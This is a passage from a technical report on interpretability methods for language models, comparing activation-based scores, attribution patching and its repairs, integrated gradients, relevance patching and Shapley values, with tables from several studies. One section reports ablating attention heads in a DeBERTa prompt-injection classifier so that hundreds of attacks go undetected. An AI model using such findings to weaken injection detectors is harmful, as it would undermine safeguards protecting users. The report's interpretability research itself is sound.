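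This seems to happen in practice. Delisle and Tan ranked latents in GPT-2 by how much ablating each one raised the loss. About 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In four models, deleting only the part of each top latent's output that lay outside the first component reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage, as the cancellation account predicts. Gradient-based rankings had the same problem, so it isn't specific to ablation.

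A simple filter removes most of these latents. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent whose squared cosine with the first component was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of latents. In the nine models for which they report this, 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then had a match in another SAE. The filter also lowered the average ablation effect of GPT-2's top 50 from 0.097 to 0.013 nats. The remaining latents were better for controlling behaviour. Using them to switch a model between "is" and "are" raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

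### Adding a direction to a measure of size

One way to improve a size-based score is to include some information about the output. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) do this for attention heads in a DeBERTa model that classifies prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are inputs written to make a language model disregard its instructions. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $k$ is

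$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\, C_{k,h}\, \alpha_k$$

where $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the projection of the head's output onto the difference between the two classes' output weights. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of what all the attention layers add to the residual stream. Both shares come from a measure of geometric closeness, which information flow routes, a way of tracing circuits, also use.

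They chose six heads by the full score, six by the projection alone and six by the contribution share alone, then ablated each set. They did this once for the heads that scored highest on correctly flagged attacks and once for those that scored highest on correctly passed benign prompts. The test set had 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Heads chosen on | Criterion | Attacks no longer caught | Benign prompts no longer passed |
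|---|---|---|---|
| Caught attacks | Full score | 257 | −50 |
| Caught attacks | Projection alone | 161 | −32 |
| Caught attacks | Contribution alone | 117 | −8 |
| Passed benign prompts | Full score | 138 | 9 |
| Passed benign prompts | Projection alone | 273 | −47 |
| Passed benign prompts | Contribution alone | 130 | 8 |

The full score did best at finding heads that the model uses to catch attacks. For benign prompts, the heads it chose had almost no effect on the decisions they were supposed to support, and the projection alone found heads with a larger effect on overall performance. Bouger and colleagues do not report ablating six random heads, so it is hard to say how much of the damage would have come from ablating any six heads. The formula may also count size twice, because a larger output already has a larger projection. The projection estimates only a direct effect.

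### From class selectivity to choosing latents for steering

Another group of scores measures what a component responds to. In image classifiers, researchers often used class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all the others, $\mu_{\text{other}}$:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

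A neuron whose activation averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a class selectivity of 0.5, even if every later layer ignores it. Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with the effects of ablation in 2018 and found that selectivity was a poor guide to how much a neuron mattered for accuracy. Later work qualified this result by showing that removing a selective neuron can sharply reduce accuracy on one class while hardly changing average accuracy, so the choice of metric matters here as well.

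The same question arises with sparse autoencoders. People usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, then use the label to decide which latent to amplify to steer a model towards a topic. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether this works by giving each latent two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how far the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens rises in the model's predictions.

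Few of the 6,800 latents sampled from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (100 from each of their 26 and 42 layers) had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and this pattern was reversed in the last third. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it moderately didn't bring the word into the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about hair.

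Arad and colleagues then steered with each latent and counted how often its 20 tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Removing latents at random did not produce a similar increase. Part of the improvement arises because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a stronger test, in which another language model judges whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table gives the AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B.

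| Latents used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's own choice | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| AxBench's choice by how well activations detect the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement by comparing its filtered results with the scores published in AxBench. Compared with its own unfiltered run, the improvement was 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. Asking the model to write about the concept scored 1.07, well above any of these. The second row is the most relevant to the older question about selectivity, because choosing the latents that best detected a concept did no better than AxBench's standard choice.

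The output score requires intervening on each latent, so it isn't really an activation score. Computing it took about 6 seconds per latent, or roughly 27 hours for an SAE with 16,000 latents. Taking more latents from the top of an activation-based ranking doesn't replace this test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that none of the selection methods it tested improved steadily as the number of selected latents grew, which suggests that some high-ranking latents had little effect or worked against the goal.

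### Why correlations cannot settle the effect of an intervention

More careful statistics on the same recordings would not solve this problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions about the network, no statistic calculated only from activations and outputs determines what an intervention will do.

Suppose a researcher records two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, on two prompts. They are (1, 0) on the first prompt, where the output is 1, and (3, 0) on the second, where the output is 3. Both $F = x_1$ and $F = x_1 + 100x_2$ fit these observations, but adding 1 to $x_2$ changes the output by 0 under the first function and by 100 under the second. Since $x_2$ never varied, the recordings contain no information about its effect.

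More prompts would reveal more directions, but language models have thousands. Guo, Li and Chen grouped prompts that had the same task, answer and length. Each group used for evaluation had at most 11 prompts, so the differences between its prompts covered at most 10 directions. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside those directions.

Even a perfect correlation can mislead about what affects the output. Suppose two activations always have the same value, so $H = (X, X)$, and the output depends only on the second, with $F = x_2$. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. The data would look identical if the output depended on the first activation instead. SAE latents often respond to overlapping sets of inputs, so near-duplicates of this kind are a realistic worry.

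Anyone with the model's weights can get the missing information from gradients. For an edit $\Delta(H)$, Guo, Li and Chen define the intervention's attribution as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

The calculation behind attribution patching multiplies the edit by the slope of the output on each prompt and averages the results. This average is compared with $\rho(\Delta)$, the change predicted by a linear probe, which is a straight line fitted to the recorded activations and outputs.

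### Three reasons for the gap

The two predictions differ by exactly three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

The Stein residual comes from curvature, because the slope of a line drawn between prompts can differ from the average slope at the prompts. The omitted-variable term arises when other activations vary with the one the probe uses but the intervention doesn't change them. The edit–gradient covariance appears when the edit tends to be larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive to it. Guo, Li and Chen give an example of each. The "actual change" column gives the calculated effect of the intervention.

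| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Gradient's prediction | Actual change | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Edit–gradient covariance |

In the last row, the probe is exactly right and the gradient predicts twice the true effect. When the two predictions differ, only the intervention can show which is wrong.

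### What happened in four models

Guo, Li and Chen ran these interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, recalling birthplaces and adding numbers. They chose most of the latents with FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by how much they help predict an outcome and accounts for correlations between them. They then zero-ablated one latent at a time on new prompts. The errors below are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

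| Model | Gradient: right sign | Probe: right sign | Gradient: average error | Probe: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's signs look worse than guessing partly because of how Guo, Li and Chen counted them. The probe used only activations at the last token, so it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there, and the researchers counted each of these zeros as a wrong sign. Average error is a fairer comparison, and the gradient's was still much lower in every model. Probes that used activations averaged over all positions rarely predicted zero, but they still tended to exaggerate the effects, and their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of latents.

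The probes' slopes greatly overstated the effects of steering. For the latents that FDFI chose, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. For the latents with the steepest slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. The attribution matched that measured effect almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for the attribution because a gradient measures the effect of a very small step.

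The gradient-based attribution was less accurate for larger steps. When the step was as large as the latent's highest recorded activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the latents FDFI had chosen, depending on the model. At five times that step size, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. The attribution was still closer than the probe for at least 95% of latents.

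The step size also affected which latent had the strongest steering effect. Guo, Li and Chen had 28 combinations of model and task with at least two latents to choose between. The attribution ranked the strongest latent first in all 28 with steps of one standard deviation, in 16 at the highest recorded activation, and in only 5 at five times that activation. Random choice would do so in about 3, and FDFI's own ranking did so in 2 to 4 at every step size.

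Finally, they ablated sets of up to ten latents. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets with the highest attributions had larger effects on new prompts than the sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. The result was less clear against FDFI. The attribution sets had larger effects in 23 combinations but smaller effects on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the 95% interval for the overall difference ran from −0.18 to 1.44. An observational method can therefore choose a good set of latents, even though its scores don't measure the effect of ablating them.

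### Latents that seldom fire

Sparsity makes activation scores harder to interpret. If two latents have the value 10 when they fire and 0 otherwise, but one fires on half of all prompts and the other on 1%, their variances are 25 and about 1. If both change the output equally when they fire, ranking by variance puts the rare one far too low for anyone who cares about the prompts on which it fires. But a low firing rate isn't evidence of importance, because a latent can be highly specific without affecting anything.

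Averaging activation and slope separately can also understate a rare latent's contribution. Suppose the output depends on the rare latent with a slope of 1 on the prompts where it fires and 0 on all others. Its average contribution is $0.01 \times 10 \times 1 = 0.1$, but multiplying its average activation (0.1) by its average slope (0.01) gives only 0.001. The difference is the covariance between activation and slope. Guo, Li and Chen found that this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 52% of the latents they ablated in GPT-2, and for 17% to 39% in the other three models. To score a rare latent, one should therefore multiply its activation by its slope on each prompt before averaging.

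The position at which a latent fires matters, as well as how often it fires. About 30% of the latents that FDFI chose in the Gemma models, and 37% in GPT-2, had a noticeable attribution even though the last-token probe predicted almost no effect. Nearly all of these latents never fired at the last token and act at earlier positions, like the heads that detect the repeated name in the name-completion task.

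Filters on firing rate can exclude important latents before scoring begins. Guo, Li and Chen considered only latents whose firing rates fell within a set range, which left 679 of 24,576 in GPT-2 and 648 of 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B. Many of the excluded latents probably never fire on these tasks, but we can't tell from the results whether any of them matter.

### When an activation score is good enough

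An activation score is the right measure when the claim is only about what a component detects. If a developer will use a latent only to flag a certain kind of input, and will never edit it, they need to know how accurately it fires on new examples. That accuracy is not evidence that the model uses the latent.

Variance can also be a reasonable way to choose units within a single layer, as it was in Asiaee's network for recognising digits. A researcher can check whether it suits a given layer by ablating perhaps twenty units across the range of variances and dividing each squared effect by the unit's variance. If the ratios are similar, sensitivity is fairly even across the units, and variance will put them in roughly the right order. The researcher has to repeat the check for each layer, and for language models it is worth calculating the variance with and without the tokens that have massive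 activations.

Low variation can rule out a component only if there is also a limit on sensitivity. If the slope never exceeds $G$, mean ablation can't change the output by more than $G\,|a - \bar{a}|$. This bound is zero for a component whose activation is always the same, although zero ablation might still harm the output if later layers rely on the constant. For a component that varies a little, a low score doesn't guarantee a small effect from mean ablation unless $G$ is known, and measuring a few slopes isn't enough to establish it.

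For most other purposes, these scores help researchers decide what to test first, as long as they also patch a random sample of the low scorers. They should test that sample on prompts where the behaviour occurs, since a latent that fires on one prompt in a thousand will usually be inactive on random prompts, and ablating it there will show nothing.

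## Use gradient scores to shortlist, then verify

Gradients estimate how the rest of the network responds to a component, which activation scores leave out. One backward pass computes the gradients for every component, and attribution patching uses these gradients to estimate patching effects. It is the most useful of the fast scores, but its errors are systematic, and some of them rank the most important component in a network last.

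### From a slope to a patching effect

Let $f(a)$ be the chosen measure of the output when a component has activation $a$ and everything after it recomputes. Patching changes the activation from $a$ to $a'$, so its exact effect is $f(a') - f(a)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$, with $\delta = a' - a$, gives

$$f(a') - f(a) = \delta^\top \nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In the report's earlier notation, its estimate for component $n$ is

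$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}$$

or activation difference times gradient. A forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations, and a backward pass on $x$ supplies the gradients. After that, each score takes only a few multiplications and additions. For GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position would take 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

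Researchers who prune networks were already using the same estimate. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used a first-order Taylor expansion to estimate how much removing part of an image network would change its loss. On networks adapted to recognise species of birds and flowers, this criterion worked better than ranking parts by the size of their weights or activations.

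The 30,000-fold figure comes from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which brought the method to activation patching in language models. Nanda presents the method as a flawed but fast way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check more rigorously. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) extended it to the connections between components without adding any passes.

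### The gradient column of the invented network

The invented network outputs $F = 0.01A + 3B + 2\max(C, D) + 4\min(E, 1)$, with A = 10, B = 1, C = 1, D = 0.9 and E = 3. Every reference value is 0, so the estimated fall in F for each component is its activation times its slope.

| Component | Fall in F when ablated alone | Activation × gradient | Gradient averaged along the path, component moved alone | Gradient averaged along the path, all moved together |
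|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Unlike the activation scores, the gradient scores A correctly, because the slope includes the 0.01. But it gives E a score of 0, although ablating E has a larger effect than ablating any other component. F is flat around E = 3, so the slope there doesn't reflect what happens once E drops below 1. The gradient score for C is too high, at ten times the ablation effect, because the slope of 2 holds only until C drops to 0.9, where D takes over.

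C's score of 2 is still somewhat informative, because it equals the effect of removing both C and D. E's score is the more serious error, because a researcher working down the list would reach E last.

Averaging the slope over the whole path from 0 to the component's actual value fixes both errors. For E, the slope is 4 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest, so it averages 4/3, and multiplying by E's actual value of 3 gives 4. For C, the slope is 2 over only the last tenth of the path, which gives 0.2. These values match the ablation effects exactly, but the reason they match, explained below, limits their usefulness.

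### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found E's problem inside attention heads. A head scores how well a query vector at the current position matches a key vector at each earlier position, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one position already receives almost all the attention, small changes in its score barely change the weights.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that a position has an attention weight of 0.9975, and that patching its key would lower its match score by 8 and its weight to 0.12. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts that the weight would fall by only 0.02, when it would actually fall by 0.88. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 45.

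Kramár and colleagues repair this by calculating the softmax step exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, they combine the query from the second prompt with the keys from the first and compute the attention weights that result. The estimate is then

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(w_{\text{patched}} - w\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is the vector of attention weights in the undisturbed run. The calculation for keys is similar but needs some rearranging, because the obvious method recomputes the attention pattern separately for each key. With that done, correcting every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes.

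### Effects that nearly cancel

The second failure that Kramár and colleagues describe occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and similar sizes. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

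The repair, called GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that would flow through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 36-layer version of the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.0, and blocking each of the 34 other layers gives 0.01. The result is 1.34/35, or about 0.04, which is still below the true 0.1 but moves the component up the list.

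GradDrop needs about one more backward pass per layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves this. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that miss, it must have been between two indirect paths.

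### Tests from 410 million to 12 billion parameters

Kramár and colleagues tested the plain method and the version with both repairs, AtP\*, on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each neuron, and each attention head's query, key, value and output, as a separate component at each token position. They compared the two methods with several that used no gradients. One patched components in random order, another patched random subsets, and others patched blocks of components and then searched within the blocks that had large effects.

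Attribution patching found the largest effects with much less computation than these alternatives, and AtP\* generally did even better. For attention in Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. When there were no more missed components to find, GradDrop's extra backward passes sometimes made AtP\* look worse on average.

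Those prompt pairs were closely matched, which might have made the task easy, so Kramár and colleagues also took two unrelated passages from a large text collection and patched activations from one into the other. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse. They call this tentative evidence that the method does not depend on a neat circuit or a carefully controlled prompt, though it comes from a single pair of passages.

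They also averaged over sets of prompts, one with 120 pairs about names and another on the choice between "a" and "an". The plain method still worked well, and the softmax repair still helped with attention. GradDrop helped less, because near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts. They recommend both repairs for a single prompt pair. For a set of pairs, they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention and the plain method for neurons. They take the absolute value of each pair's estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative estimates do not cancel.

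### Averaging the gradient along a path

The averaging that fixed E and C is called integrated gradients. For a component moved alone from a reference value $r$ to its actual value $a$, the score is

$$\text{IG}(n) = (a - r)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(r + t(a - r)\big)\,dt$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals $f(a) - f(r)$, the exact ablation effect. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at a limited number of points, which adds some error. Ten evenly spaced points give E a score of 3.6 instead of 4.

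This version makes little sense as a shortcut. For each component, it needs a forward and a backward pass at every point on the path, while measuring the effect directly needs one forward pass. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching each head separately would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt and leave no approximation error.

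The faster version moves all the components together, or moves the input and lets the components change as a result. With ten points, this takes ten forward and ten backward passes, however many components there are. Zhang and Wang scored the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 on 100 examples this way in 4.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for plain attribution patching.

But the joint version divides up the total effect of ablating every component, whereas single ablations measure the effect of removing each one alone. In the last column of the table, the five scores add up to 9.1, which is how much F falls when every component is ablated. C scores 2 because it stays ahead of D all along the path, so D never takes over. E gets its full 4 either way, so the joint version can still correct the score of a saturated component.

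### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the two forward passes and one backward pass but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an image classifier's output back to its input. Most of the change is in treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. These include the scale factor in normalisation and, when an MLP's activation function is written as the input times a multiplier, that multiplier.

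Applying this idea to E means writing $\min(E, 1)$ as E × 1/3 and holding the 1/3 fixed. The score is 4 × 1/3 × 3 = 4, which is correct. The rule uses the slope of a straight line from zero to a point in place of the slope at that point. It is exact here only because the reference value is zero. If patching changed E from 3 to 2, F would not change, but the rule would predict a fall of 1.33.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models. The table gives Pearson correlations for five of the models, first for plain attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

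| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The improvement from relevance patching is largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Some of it may come from a single component, GPT-2 small's first MLP, because plain attribution patching is especially inaccurate there and Pearson's correlation depends heavily on the largest values. Nanda had also noticed this inaccuracy, and suggested that the first MLP acts as an extension of the token embeddings, which take a separate value for each token and so leave a linear estimate little to interpolate between. Relevance patching was much less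 accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models. It also needs rules suited to each architecture, which an ordinary gradient doesn't.

Two improved scores can disagree. Li and Subramani computed relevance patching and joint integrated gradients on the same examples in five models, and the two scores' rank correlation averaged only 0.36. The circuits that the two methods selected for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, while the circuits that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks shared 56%. Some disagreement is expected, because the joint path measures something other than the effect of patching one component at a time. Still, a shortlist made with only one of these methods depends heavily on which one is used.

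### Gradients of a network's own training loss

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a much worse failure. McCann trained five small transformers to track nested brackets, then used attribution patching to predict how much the loss would change when each component was replaced by its mean. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. In a fully trained Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05. Integrated gradients, moving one component at a time, gave correlations of more than 0.99 in the small models and 0.98 in Pythia.

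McCann's explanation is that training has brought these networks close to a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small and mostly noise. If shrinking or enlarging a component's output by 1% would lower the average loss, training would probably have made that change already. The average loss therefore barely changes when the output is scaled slightly, even if removing the component entirely would do great damage. McCann's predictions for Pythia were indeed 10 to 100 times too small.

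This argument applies to the loss that training minimised, averaged over ordinary text, not to a logit difference on a set of chosen prompts. The Pythia models that Kramár and colleagues tested were also fully trained, and so was the Pythia-70M in the table above, where plain attribution patching reached correlations between 0.51 and 0.98. McCann's Pythia test also used only eight passages and six components, each a whole layer. The test is good evidence against using attribution patching to predict changes in average loss, but weak evidence against using it for specific behaviours.

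McCann recommends integrated gradients as the default for predicting patch effects. But they were guaranteed to succeed in this test because the score equals the ablation effect, apart from the error of approximating the integral with 32 points. McCann acknowledges this and calls the result a check that the calculation works.

### Second-order corrections

Attribution patching drops everything in the Taylor expansion after the first-order term. Zhang and Wang add back the second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. The full Hessian $H$ would be impossible to write out for a large model, but differentiating the gradient along $\delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ directly. For large changes, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

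| Model and task | Plain | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, each head alone, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The correction works well on name completion in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, integrated gradients for each head alone should come close to the exact effect, but they leave an error of about 41%. Curvature is unlikely to account for most of that, so the reference experiment and the gradient calculation may differ in some other way.

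Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score is its size relative to the plain estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}|}$$

In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Head 4.11 in GPT-2, which attribution patching ranked too low, scored 1.32. The correction raised its estimated effect from 0.17 to 0.40, still well short of the true 0.77.

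The same thing happens in the invented example of saturated attention. The reliability score is about 4, so the warning works. But the corrected prediction is a fall of 0.10, when the true fall is 0.88. For E, the second derivative at E = 3 is zero and a single correction changes nothing, while five steps recover 2.4 of the 4. (By convention, Zhang and Wang flag every component whose plain estimate is exactly zero, so E would at least get a warning.)

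These corrections also take more compute than patching when applied to one component at a time, because each component then needs a forward pass and two backward passes. The method saves compute only if one product $H\delta$ is used for many components, and Zhang and Wang describe computing it for all of them together. But the result for each component then includes its interactions with the others. For example, suppose the output is the product of two components, each with a value of 1 and a reference value of 0. The plain gradient gives each component's exact effect, −1, but the joint correction changes both estimates to −0.5.

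It may be better to spend the compute on exact measurements. Zhang and colleagues compared the second-order correction with their method of patching a small sample of neurons and shifting the other estimates by the median error. In Gemma 2 9B, the sampling method had a lower average error than one-step corrections, multi-step corrections and integrated gradients at the settings they tested. In Qwen3-32B, sampling 1% of the neurons in each layer gave 14% to 18% less error than spending the same time checking the largest estimates. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons were enough for most of the benefit in Gemma.

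### Where the estimate holds

Zhang and Wang also show which components suit attribution patching by measuring its median error relative to the true effect, over many components and prompts.

| Component | Plain attribution patching | After a one-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Attention heads | 4–7% | about 1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
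| Residual stream | 42–45% | 14% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer (one model) | 46% | 16% |

Kramár and colleagues point out that patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same effect on the output. The gradient estimate is far more accurate after the function, because it no longer has to approximate the function's curve with a straight line. Gradient estimates are less accurate for large components, partly because normalisation makes the effect of a change depend on its size relative to the whole residual stream, and replacing the stream itself is the largest possible change.

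These medians understate the errors on important components, because most components have little effect. On the five heads with the largest effects, the errors were 15% to 22% for name completion and 42% to 69% for factual recall. The tasks may differ because Zhang and Wang swapped names in the name completion prompts but inserted a random token in the factual recall prompts.

Larger changes to the activation generally mean larger errors. In GPT-2 on name completion, the median error for heads was 5% when the replacement activation came from another prompt and 13% when it was zero. Guo, Li and Chen found the same pattern when steering with SAE latents.

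The estimate is therefore most reliable for heads and individual neurons, when the replacement values come from similar prompts and the metric measures a specific behaviour. It is least reliable for whole layers, the residual stream, and queries and keys without the softmax correction, or when the metric is average training loss.

### From shortlist to verified list

1. Count the components. If patching all of them is affordable, as it usually is for whole layers, do that and skip the scores.
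2. Read neurons after the activation function, and measure a logit difference or the log-probability of a particular answer.
3. Compute the attribution scores for each prompt pair, take absolute values, and average them. Recompute the softmax for queries and keys, and add GradDrop if there is only one pair.
4. Run a second backward pass on the other prompt and score the components from that end too. A component that is saturated on one prompt may not be on the other. In the invented network, the slope at E = 0 gives E a score of 12, which is three times too high but puts it first. Relevance patching can add further candidates for little extra compute.
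5. Combine the lists by taking components that rank high on any of them. Averaging the ranks could push E back down.
6. Patch the candidates one at a time, from the top, on prompts that played no part in the scoring. Choose the stopping point in advance.
7. Patch a random sample of the components below the stopping point, or use random subsets to bound the largest effect that the scores could have missed.
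8. Report the measured effects for the components that were patched, and label any remaining gradient scores as estimates.

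## Use Shapley-style scores when components overlap

Single ablations and most gradient scores leave the rest of the network intact, so they can make two overlapping components both look unimportant. The Shapley value instead averages a component's effect over many versions of the network with different parts missing. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players.

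### Dividing up the total effect

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components, and let $v(S)$ be the output when the components in a subset $S$ keep their activations and all the others take replacement values. The function $v$ is the value function, and $v(\varnothing)$, the output with every component replaced, is the baseline. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

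The term in square brackets is the change in the output when we add component $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. So if we restore the components one at a time in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when we restore component $i$.

In any one order, the rises add up to the difference between the full output and the baseline. Their averages must do the same:

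$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

Shapley proved that only one rule has this adding-up property and also meets three other conditions: interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the output gets zero, and the shares for the sum of two metrics are the sums of the shares for each. These conditions are meant to make the division of credit fair, but a researcher doesn't always want to know how to divide credit fairly.

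### The Shapley column of the invented network

C and D affect F only through the term $2\max(C, D)$. With a baseline of 0, C alone gives 2, D alone gives 1.8, and the two together give 2. C adds 2 if it comes before D and 0.2 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.1. D adds 1.8 if it comes before C and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 0.9. The other three components don't interact with anything, so their values equal their single-ablation effects.

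| Component | Ablated alone | Gradient along the path, all moved together | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 7.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The 0 for D correctly measures the effect of removing D alone. The 0.9 is D's share of the full 9.1, and it is substantial because D performs C's function whenever C is missing.

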